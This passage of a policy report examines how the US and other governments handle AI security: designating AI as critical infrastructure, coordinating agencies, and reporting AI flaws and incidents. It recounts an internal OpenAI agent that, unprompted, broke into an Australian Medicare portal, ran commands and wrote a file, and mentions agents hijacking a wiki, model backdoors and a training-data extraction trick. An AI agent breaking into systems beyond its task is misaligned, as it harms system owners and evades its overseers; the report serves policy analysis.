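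CISA is not in the group, which could make it harder for the Force to work with operators, experts told Geller (2026) in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. But CISA still takes part in Gold Eagle, and the White House has exempted the agency from hiring limits. The agency has added more than 200 people and expects to add over 400 more, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*.

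### How agencies compete for the lead

In October 2025 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross complained that cybersecurity had "no single coordinating authority" (FedTech, *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats*, 2025). Since then the White House has spread AI security across more agencies. Bessent's Treasury leads the clearinghouse, the NSA's director decides which models need special attention, and Clayton chairs the Force.

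CAISI's leading role in testing AI shrank quickly. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said the centre would be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. A year later, Trump's order gave the department only a consulting role in designing the government's tests of models' hacking abilities. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had wanted a bigger part in evaluating advanced models.

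The Justice Department set up its own AI task force in October. One of its jobs is to keep prosecutors' offices from interfering with one another's work, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). In November the White House announced it would reorganise its cyber teams under two national security councils, including the office Cairncross leads, and Trump nominated Kirsten Davies to run that office.

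Some overlap between agencies is useful because the Treasury knows banks, the NSA knows foreign hackers, and one agency may notice a flaw that another missed. But a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw could reasonably call the Treasury, CISA, the NSA or Michael's office, and each might assume that another was warning the electricity companies. The Force could settle who does what, but it is temporary. Its charter reportedly allows officials to extend its work or hand it to an existing agency.

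### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs, who can call hearings and issue subpoenas. They have promised to investigate AI companies, including how those companies disclose safety incidents. A committee could therefore demand internal records about a flaw that a developer never made public.

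Passing laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House to override him.

Democrats also disagree about who in Congress should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, said in October that he might create a special committee, but some future committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their authority. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to look into serious AI failures and advise Congress on its response. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so its members will depend on what companies and agencies choose to tell them.

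## Would designating AI as critical infrastructure help?

Designation would give the AI industry a lead agency in the American government, free security help and a regular forum with officials. By itself, it would not let anyone order a developer to repair a faulty model, nor would it reveal to an electricity company which model its vendor uses. How much it helped would depend on which parts of AI it covered and what the government did afterwards.

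### Two proposals that cover different things

The American Security Project's think-tank report *Securing the Stack* (June 2026) proposes making AI data centres the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge. It would limit the sector to the largest sites, using a threshold from a July 2025 executive order on building permits. That order covers facilities needing more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, roughly what 80,000 American homes use.

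The report is mainly about saboteurs, drones, hackers and power shortages. A sector made up of buildings and their equipment would not cover a backdoor in a model. The threshold may also miss some important buildings, because many of the cloud data centres where AI companies rent space are used mostly for other work.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a much broader sector in August. It would include chipmakers, model developers, delivery platforms and data centres, as well as power lines and fibre links built specifically for AI data centres. CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would decide which systems belong based on their capabilities, their uses and the harm they could do.

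The group recommends an "AI-specific" lead agency. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the paper, says in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that CISA makes the most sense for the role because it already manages eight sectors and works across the whole government.

### What designation does, and what needs a new law

The President could create either sector by amending or replacing NSM-22, the 2024 memorandum that lists the current 16 sectors. Under the U.S. Code (2021), the new sector's lead agency would have the usual coordinating duties, recommend security measures and chair a council of the government bodies involved. None of those duties would let it give companies orders.

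Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the memorandum to go further by adding AI to the national risk plan that goes to the President every two years, and by having intelligence agencies assess threats to the industry and share what they can. CyberScoop reports that designated companies can also get incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often for free. Free software would matter little to a company as rich as Anthropic, but classified warnings about foreign spies would be more useful because it can't buy them.

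Binding rules and new funding are mostly up to Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to have CISA set up a task force that would audit AI data centres and help write enforceable standards. It also wants Congress to fund security research through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Both groups expect designation to bring AI companies under the 2022 incident-reporting law, but in May CISA (2026) was still taking comments on the rule that would implement that law.

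The American Security Project also suggests that Congress could pass H.R. 5927 instead of waiting for the President. But the group describes the bill as extending the Defense Production Act to AI infrastructure projects. That could help get data centres built, but it isn't the same as giving them a lead agency.

Designation would have helped modestly in the earlier hypothetical case of a bank, an electricity company and an intelligence agency that share a flawed model. The developer could have told its lead agency about the flaw on Thursday, and the agency could have asked the Treasury and the Energy Department to warn their sectors. Nobody could have warned the electricity company by name, because nobody knew it used the model, but a general warning might still have prompted its engineers to ask their vendor about it.

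### Does AI pass CISA's four tests?

AI probably passes the test of common function. Chip designers, data centres and developers together produce one thing, the output of AI models, much as gas wells, pipelines and power stations together supply energy. Energy is a sector even though people mostly use electricity as a means to something else, so AI could be one too, even if it is only a tool for functions that other sectors already cover. For example, when a bank uses a model to catch fraud, the function is payments, which the finance sector covers.

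The evidence of a debilitating effect is better for data centres than for models. Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf disrupted banks and payment companies. For models, the American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the public sector, in which the AI's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects people or national security. That number doesn't show how serious it would be if the AI stopped, since a late benefits decision does much less harm than a closed emergency ward.

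Competing models were still available when civilian agencies quickly removed Claude and when Fable 5 was temporarily lost in 2026, so neither event was a severe test. Losing several leading models at once, or discovering that one had been giving bad advice for months, could be far worse. The criterion for designation is what a disruption could do, so models may meet it before any disaster has happened, but the case for designating them still rests largely on growing dependence.

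The strongest argument for designating AI as critical infrastructure is that its governance is inadequate. No American agency has a clear general power to make a developer fix a model, and the American Security Project adds that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. The best argument against designation is that officials could reasonably wait to see whether existing measures work before adding a sector. The government has set up the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws, given the NSA a role in identifying models with dangerous hacking abilities, and created the Super Intelligence Force. But developers' participation is mostly voluntary, the Force is temporary, and Gold Eagle may not cover flaws inside a model.

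The hardest test to judge is whether coordination would help. A flaw in a shared model can affect many companies and sectors, so someone has to pass the warning on. Developers already have some ways to warn each other. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. That agreement doesn't include the hospitals and utilities that use the models. An AI sector might not include them either, because they would stay in their own sectors. They most need a way for warnings to pass between sectors, and a seventeenth sector would help them only if its lead agency created one.

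### Why space and the bioeconomy stayed off the list

President Biden's 2024 memorandum added neither of CISA's two candidates for new critical infrastructure sectors, space systems and the bioeconomy (biotechnology and the industries based on it). According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, senior officials said that space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate space sector made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks "were not unique enough".

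The group argues that AI differs from both. The Federal Communications Commission and the Pentagon already oversee much of the space industry, but no comparable regulator covers AI. AI also has risks with no parallel elsewhere, such as poisoned training data, stolen weights and a single compromised model that affects everything built on it.

The comparison with the bioeconomy is fairly sound. Many recent attacks on AI products used ordinary software weaknesses, but an ordinary security review could miss a backdoor hidden in a model's weights.

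The comparison with space is less convincing. Officials said they declined to designate space because it was spread across many sectors, not because regulators had its risks under control. AI is spread at least as widely, as the group's own list of uses shows, so the same reasoning would rule out AI too. But that reasoning may have been wrong. A component that many sectors use can fail in all of them at once, which is a good argument for making somebody responsible for it.

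Officials could also assign that responsibility without creating a sector. Most AI companies already fit the information technology sector, which the Department of Homeland Security leads through CISA. If CISA also led an AI sector, many developers would keep their current lead agency. They would gain their own council and perhaps staff, but the department could provide those inside the existing sector. In January 2017, for example, the department made election systems a subsector of government facilities without waiting for Congress.

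Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a September bill that takes a similar approach to biotechnology and would protect the industry "without adding a new sector". The Department of Homeland Security would have 45 days to plan how to identify biotechnology companies, tell them which existing sectors cover them and get them onto the right councils. It would later check which important areas were still unprotected. A similar bill for AI would avoid much of the argument about whether AI is a sector. If the biotechnology bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

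### Would CISA have the staff?

A House subcommittee held a hearing on 29 April 2026 about whether data centres should become a separate critical infrastructure sector. Its Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, said the current framework did not make clear which agency should understand the risk, work with the industry or lead the response to an attack. ClearanceJobs reports that one reason for concern is that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63% of the market. Mark Montgomery (2026), who had co-written the 2023 proposal to designate space systems as critical infrastructure, warned in written testimony that Chinese hackers had infiltrated American transport, energy and water systems to prepare for a future crisis.

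Several security specialists who spoke to ClearanceJobs supported designation but doubted it would achieve much alone. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs complained that Washington keeps "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it".

CISA's recent history supports him. The agency lost about a third of its workforce in the first year of President Trump's second term, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and did not get initial access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did. An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom at CISA to share information with.

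CISA is hiring again, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, wants people who can "pivot from day to day" (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). Generalists make sense for a small agency with many emergencies, but hiring them doesn't suggest that CISA is building a team able to judge whether retraining has removed a backdoor.

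Supporters can reply that designation has to come before money, because an agency rarely gets staff for a job nobody has given it. The election subsector only partly supports this argument. Its designation in 2017 helped make the case for federal funding of a centre that shared threat information with election offices, but CISA ended that funding in 2025.

### Who would be in charge of the sector, and where would it end?

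Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, expects agencies to fight over which of them would lead an AI sector. The Commerce and Treasury departments have both taken larger roles in AI under Trump. Hayden told CyberScoop that the attempt to create a space sector had been "as complicated as trying to find an owner", since everyone in government has to agree on the lead agency. He still thinks the most advanced models will one day count as critical infrastructure, through either a new sector or an existing one.

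Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center and co-wrote the Carnegie study *Load-Bearing*, also expects data centre operators and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated eventually. He is less sure that the sector system is the right tool. The existing 16 sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning", he told CyberScoop, so telling AI companies to work like the rest would not give them a clear model to follow. He also stressed that each existing sector must work out how it depends on AI. A water utility, for example, would still have to do this if AI companies were designated.

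Sectors seem to matter less to Andersen than they do in either proposal. In March he said the government shouldn't stick rigidly to its list of lead agencies, and that relationships should guide who takes charge, CyberScoop reported. His focus on "crown jewels" in conference remarks reported by GovCIO Media, and his view that data centres are "probably critical", put him closer to the American Security Project than to the broader proposal. His flexible approach could work well between people who know one another, but a small developer that has just found a dangerous flaw would probably prefer to have one fixed number to call.

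Any boundary around the AI sector would be difficult to draw. Americans for Responsible Innovation defines the sector as organisations and facilities whose "primary purpose" is AI. A general cloud data centre that hosts several AI companies might not meet that definition, even though a fire there could stop all of their products. An American hospital can also download a Chinese model and run it on its own machines. The model's developer would have no seat on an American council and no reason to warn anyone.

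Existing sectors also have unclear boundaries, and that hasn't made them useless. But the old national database of key assets included petting zoos, which shows what can happen when officials write a broad definition and sort out the details later. The proposed assessment of which AI systems matter would therefore need to happen before companies and agencies had put much effort into the label.

### Would designation favour large companies or increase state control?

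Large developers can afford to send experts to government meetings and may help write standards that smaller competitors struggle to meet. This is a real risk once standards become compulsory, but a smaller one while participation is voluntary. Limiting the sector to very large data centres would spare small companies most of the cost but leave them without the help that designation brings.

Some supporters of designation want to avoid new rules. In a commentary for SC Media, Travis Rosiek of the security company Rubrik called for AI's designation but said it shouldn't be a "regulatory hammer" that slows deployment. He wants organisations to put more effort into recovering from attacks, which would also benefit companies that sell recovery products. Designation with no duties would avoid the cost to business, but it would leave developers free to spend too little on preventing flaws that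 mostly hurt other people.

Others may fear that the government would use designation to take control of AI companies. The government can already intervene without designation, as it showed when it threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act and later restricted Fable 5. But designation could make intervention easier. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the lead agency to be able to coordinate the use of that act to secure essential supplies. If Congress wants companies to report their weaknesses openly, it would help to limit by law what officials may do with the reports.

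### Could the government add companies one at a time?

On 1 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security created the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), a framework for working with companies. It replaced the arrangements the department had ended in March 2025. The Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026) describes it as an advisory body with councils for sectors, regions, industries and cross-sector problems. CyberScoop reported that CISA appoints the members and that key meetings are exempt from public transparency laws.

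Hayden says ANCHOR-CI also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could therefore add OpenAI or Anthropic to the information technology sector without a presidential memorandum or a new act of Congress. A cross-sector council might be even more useful, because it could bring together a developer, a bank and an electricity company.

The companies would still only give advice. ANCHOR-CI also expires after two years unless the department renews it, and the sudden end of its predecessor gives companies a reason to hesitate before sharing secrets. Kolasky considers it an open question whether the new framework will work better than the old one. Closed meetings may encourage candour, but they make it harder for outsiders to see whether a few large companies dominate.

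Another option is NSM-22's list of "systemically important entities", the organisations whose failure could do the widest harm. It could include a major developer without including every AI start-up. The government has not published the list, and an AI company could already be on it. The list mainly affects who gets priority for government help.

CISA had started work on the idea before the memorandum. PubKGroup's *CISA Identifying Critical Infrastructure in Advance of Legislation to Regulate It* reports that Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, was mapping such companies while Congress considered a law requiring it. Congress left a proposal to add security duties for companies on the list out of the annual defence act in December 2022. An earlier list, under a 2013 executive order, had excluded commercial information technology products, which would have kept most AI models off it.

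### Regulating the supplier directly

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, goes further than any of these American arrangements. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology service contracts and the important subcontractors involved. Regulators use the registers to find suppliers on which many firms depend, and can designate those suppliers as critical.

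An EU authority can demand information from a critical supplier and inspect it. If the supplier refuses, the authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The authority's recommendations on how to fix a problem are not binding, but as a last resort national regulators can make banks stop using the service. That threat may persuade a supplier that would ignore a non-binding request from an agency like CISA.

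Under DORA, the bank in the earlier example might have had to list the model's developer as a subcontractor in a register, and its regulator might have noticed that other banks used the same one. But DORA covers only finance, so the electricity company would still not have had this information. Neither designation proposal would by itself create a register like DORA's.

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties" to the financial sector. The Treasury chooses the suppliers, and financial regulators can then set rules for them, investigate them and, in serious cases, restrict the services they provide. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers. A separate bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed letting regulators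 designate critical suppliers to essential services outside finance.

American bank regulators can already examine some technology suppliers under a 1962 law, but full oversight of AI developers that serve every sector would need new legislation.

| Route | New American law needed? | What it could make an AI developer do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new AI or data centre sector | No | Nothing by itself | Nobody gains the power to order repairs |
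| Adding companies through ANCHOR-CI | No | Nothing, as the councils only advise | Depends on trust, and may end after two years |
| Listing systemically important entities | No | Nothing by itself | Customers can't see who is listed |
| Overseeing critical third parties | Yes, for most sectors | Answer questions and accept inspections | The EU and UK financial regimes leave out other users |

If the aim is only better communication, ANCHOR-CI could provide much of what a new sector would, and sooner. The European approach is more promising for finding out who depends on a model and making its developer deal with a flaw. It is also the most expensive for regulators, who would need staff who can inspect an AI developer. Passing a law also doesn't ensure that anyone will use it, as Britain's slow start shows.

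### Has any government designated an AI developer?

No government appears to have designated a company as critical infrastructure, or as a critical supplier, mainly because it develops AI models. The EU came closest in November 2025, when it published its first list of critical suppliers under DORA, based on how much financial firms depend on them. The 19 companies included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. All three also develop AI, but specialists such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral were not on the list. The EU's AI Act separately puts extra duties on general-purpose models that it classes as posing "systemic risk", but it classifies them mainly by their capabilities and the computing power used to train them.

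In the United States, Anthropic has received a formal designation of the opposite kind, as a supply chain risk.

The US position on critical infrastructure does not appear to have changed since September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* describes CISA's new strategy to 2030, published in October, which treats AI as a technology to assess, use and secure. In November, MeriTalk's *CISA Taps Brian Mazanec to Lead Infrastructure Security Division* still referred to 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

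The Democrats who take control of Congress in January may have other priorities for data centres. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio plans a "mega data center bill" that covers electricity costs, water use, the environment and secret agreements with local officials, according to *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026). Within the executive branch, the next likely occasion for a change is the report that the Super Intelligence Force must give Trump. The force's current term ends in February 2027.

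## Who should be told about AI flaws, and who should inspect the systems?

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending broke into a government website and read files that were not public. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. Australia now plans to make AI companies report such incidents, and some American lawmakers want similar requirements. One Senate bill would also give the NSA access to the strongest models before their release.

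### The break-in at the Medicare portal

The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent found that it could send commands to the portal's server through a public page without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

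Nobody noticed the break-in for 55 days. OpenAI's security team documented it by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, but waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. They rated the impact as low. The Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email.

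OpenAI's email may have slowed the response. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" in the portal, and Services Australia handled it as one, but the more important fact was that an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to. On 19 September, an aide to the minister texted to ask whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute, and it had not.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him saying OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

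The government also had reasons to delay disclosure. On 18 September the agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The public learned of it on 24 September. A short delay can give an agency time to secure its systems, but it also lets officials decide when to admit that they missed an intrusion.

### Would any law have required earlier notice?

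Australian law probably did not require OpenAI to report its bot's breach of a health system. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions new laws requiring firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. But the 72-hour duty in the Cyber Security Act 2024 covers ransom payments, as Protiviti (2026) explains, and nobody paid a ransom. Other Australian rules require infrastructure operators to report attacks on their own systems, and organisations that lose personal data to tell the privacy regulator.

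Those rules rely on the victim to report an intrusion. Services Australia couldn't report one it didn't know about, and Kwon agreed that the agency might never have found out without OpenAI's email. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to tell the government, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

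It is less clear whether the break-in was a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says it broke no current law, but the police gave a narrower reason for not investigating, that nobody had formally reported a crime.

American and European rules would not have helped Australia much either. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. But it counts a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, so the Medicare case would not qualify on that ground. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked, although the Commission would not say when it arrived. Even a prompt report to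 the Commission would not by itself have warned Australia.

A 72-hour deadline, counted from 12 August, would have brought the news to Canberra 26 days sooner, but it would not have shortened the 55 days before 12 August. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident may even discourage it from looking for incidents, which is expensive. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents. A reporting law would therefore work better alongside a duty to keep records and monitor agents while they run.

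A legal duty to report breaches doesn't guarantee prompt reporting. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an official audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia had to report to the privacy regulator. The agency reported 117 of them 50 or more days after learning about them.

Australia's new rules are still mostly plans. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted 18 recommendations from a government review and said that AI companies would have to report breaches. He also promised a regulator that could impose "significant penalties", with legislation due in 2027. The recommendations are more tentative than his announcement. Under one, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government would "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. Under another, officials would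 explore legal protection for companies that report early, including about near misses. A third raises the possibility of a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

A company that fears prosecution will have its lawyers check every sentence before it warns anyone, but giving it immunity for reporting may make it less careful to prevent the incident. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by protecting the contents of a timely report while still allowing punishment for carelessness proved from other evidence.

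### How software makers handle a reported flaw

OpenAI's email to Services Australia followed a routine called coordinated disclosure, though rather late. In this routine, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately. The maker confirms the flaw, works out which versions have it and prepares a fix. If several companies use the same code, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can warn them all and agree with them on a common publication date. The maker then publishes the fix for users to install, along with a description of the flaw, which usually gets a number in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to it.

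People who find flaws set deadlines for fixing them because some makers would otherwise do nothing. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center normally allows 45. After that they may publish the flaw even if there is no fix, on the theory that users who know about it can at least protect themselves.

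AI is putting pressure on this timetable even for ordinary software. In October 2026 governments and companies hurried to fix critical flaws in a programming language that runs many of the world's websites. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that someone had found the flaws with an OpenAI model. Digi24's *„Inteligența artificială este aici. Nu putem da timpul înapoi* identifies the language as PHP and reports that several governments temporarily took their websites offline. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If that is even roughly right, a finder who waits 90 days may be giving attackers time to find the same flaw.

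### Where AI does not fit the routine

A person who finds a way to mislead an AI model may not know whom to tell. An attack that beats the most resistant model may work on most of the others too, as the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues suggested. Whoever finds such an attack would have to warn a dozen developers, who would have to warn the vendors that build on their models. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a better version but can't update the copies that people already run.

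The deadline also assumes that the maker can finish the repair. In 2023 a team led by Milad Nasr found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. ChatGPT began to refuse such requests, but this did not remove the memorised data from the model. While a software company can usually say which version is safe, an AI developer may only be able to say that an attack now works less often.

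Publishing an AI flaw is also riskier than publishing a software flaw. An attacker often needs skill to turn a description of a software flaw into a working attack, but anyone can paste in a sentence that misleads a chatbot. A finder could publish the models affected, the possible harm and the precautions, and withhold the sentence. That would suit a flaw with no reliable fix, but outside researchers would need at least a confidential copy of the sentence to check the developer's claim to have dealt with the flaw.

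*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting AI flaws. Reports would follow a standard form, so that a developer could reproduce a problem and judge how serious it was. Developers would set up programmes to receive reports about security and a wide range of other harms, and promise not to sue or ban people who tested their models in good faith. A new centre would pass each report to every developer, vendor and public body that might need it.

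The promise not to sue matters because many developers' terms of use forbid the kind of testing that finds flaws. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but it is unclear whether that covers testing a model for problems such as dangerous medical advice. President Trump's June 2026 order made it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. The order isn't aimed at researchers, but a cautious researcher might want a written promise before using an AI agent to test someone else's system.

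The proposed centre would be most useful when several organisations share a flaw without knowing it, as the bank and the electricity company did in the earlier case. But spies and criminals would want to steal its list of unrepaired flaws, and it might receive more bad reports than it could handle. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 after people sent them large numbers of worthless reports written by AI.

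No existing body appears to cover everything that centre would, since the Treasury's Gold Eagle clearinghouse is designed for software flaws. Warner's bill would update the government's procedures for vulnerabilities and create databases of AI incidents, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.

### Can companies share warnings without being sued?

A developer that warns its competitors about a flaw may worry about lawsuits from customers, or about breaking competition law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces those worries for American companies. It protects them when they share "cyber threat indicators" with one another or with the government, as long as they follow its rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information. (The act and the agency CISA have the same initials but are separate things.)

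The act lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026, and a spending law then extended it to 30 September 2026. It still applies in December only if Congress extended it again, so a company should confirm that before relying on its protection. Companies may share warnings without the act, but their lawyers are likely to want more time to approve each one.

The act covers some AI flaws more clearly than others. Its definition of an indicator includes a weakness in software or procedures that could help someone defeat a security control. A hidden instruction that makes an agent hand over a confidential file seems to qualify. A model that mistranslates a military abbreviation does not defeat a security control, so the act might not protect a company that warned others about the flaw.

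### What the main rules require

The American rules and proposals leave most of the initiative with companies. The table compares them with the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | Who must act, and when | Penalty | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Developers may give the government their strongest models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | None | In force since 2 June 2026; voluntary for developers |
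| White House accord (US) | Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 | None | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |
| S. 5061 (US) | Developers would give the NSA access at least 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day | Senate bill, introduced on 21 July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Developers would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million a day for each violation | House bill, text dated 22 July 2026 |
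| CIRCIA (US) | Infrastructure operators report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 | Subpoena, then court action | Law since 2022, but the duty depends on a final rule that companies were still awaiting in September 2026 |
| AI Act (EU) | Developers of models with "systemic risk" report serious incidents without undue delay | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |

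Executive Order 14409 expressly bars using its testing framework to create a compulsory licence for new models, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*. Officials had 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and the voluntary scheme for early access. A few days after that deadline, five Democratic senators complained that the government's treatment of new models was unpredictable and its standards for judging them opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because attackers could learn from a published test which abilities the government fears most. But secrecy also makes it hard for developers to know whether their models meet the standard.

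The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) has the same limitation as Australia's existing laws, because it requires the attacked organisation to report. A power company would have to report a break-in to its network, but the developer whose agent broke in would not, unless it was also a covered operator and suffered the incident itself.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Fortune attributes deadlines of 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe to that article, but they come from a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. The code also sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. A company that hasn't signed the code could still be fined for reporting late, but the Commission would have to argue that the delay was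 undue.

The AI Act excludes purely military and national security systems, which leaves a gap when an army and a civilian company use the same model. If a European army discovered that its version of a commercial model ignored certain warnings, the act would not require it to tell the developer, and the developer couldn't report a flaw it didn't know about. If the same flaw later caused serious harm at a hospital, the developer would have to report that harm.

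These laws mostly require companies to report incidents rather than flaws. A developer that discovers a backdoor in its own model before anyone uses it may not have to report it under the EU's incident rule or CIRCIA. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw in a software product within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. These reporting duties were due to start on 11 September 2026. The Act covers online services only in limited circumstances. China's 2021 rule goes furthest, covering even flaws that nobody has exploited yet, but the reports also reach Chinese intelligence.

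### What would the FRONTIER Act have changed?

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the American proposal closest to the Medicare case. It would require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The term covers stolen or altered model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It also covers harm from a realised catastrophic risk, for which the bill sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

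The Medicare break-in would qualify only as a loss of control, which the bill does not define. OpenAI could argue that it never lost control because it could have stopped the agent at any time. A regulator could answer that the company didn't know there was anything to stop. The regulator might well win, because the bill, unlike California's law, does not require that the loss of control injure anyone.

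But OpenAI would have reported to the US Commerce Department. The section that sets the deadline does not require anyone to tell the victim or a foreign government. If a model posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. In most other cases, American officials would have to decide whether to warn anyone else, and the law would set no deadline for doing so.

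Members of the public could also report incidents. The department would have to read every report from a developer but could ignore reports from everyone else. This would keep its workload manageable but give outside researchers less than Longpre and colleagues wanted for them.

### Should the NSA test models before release?

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061; U.S. Senate, 2026) would combine compulsory testing with voluntary incident reporting, according to *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would instead make incident reporting compulsory and leave model inspections to licensed private organisations.

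Under Warner's scheme, as described in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would decide which tests identify a dangerous model. At least 21 days before releasing such a model, its developer would have to give the NSA the weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA would test the model and offer guidance, but the developer could release it without following that guidance. A developer that refused access would get seven days' notice to comply, then face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

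A very large company might be able to afford that fine. At the minimum rate it would come to $36.5 million a year, though courts could set it higher.

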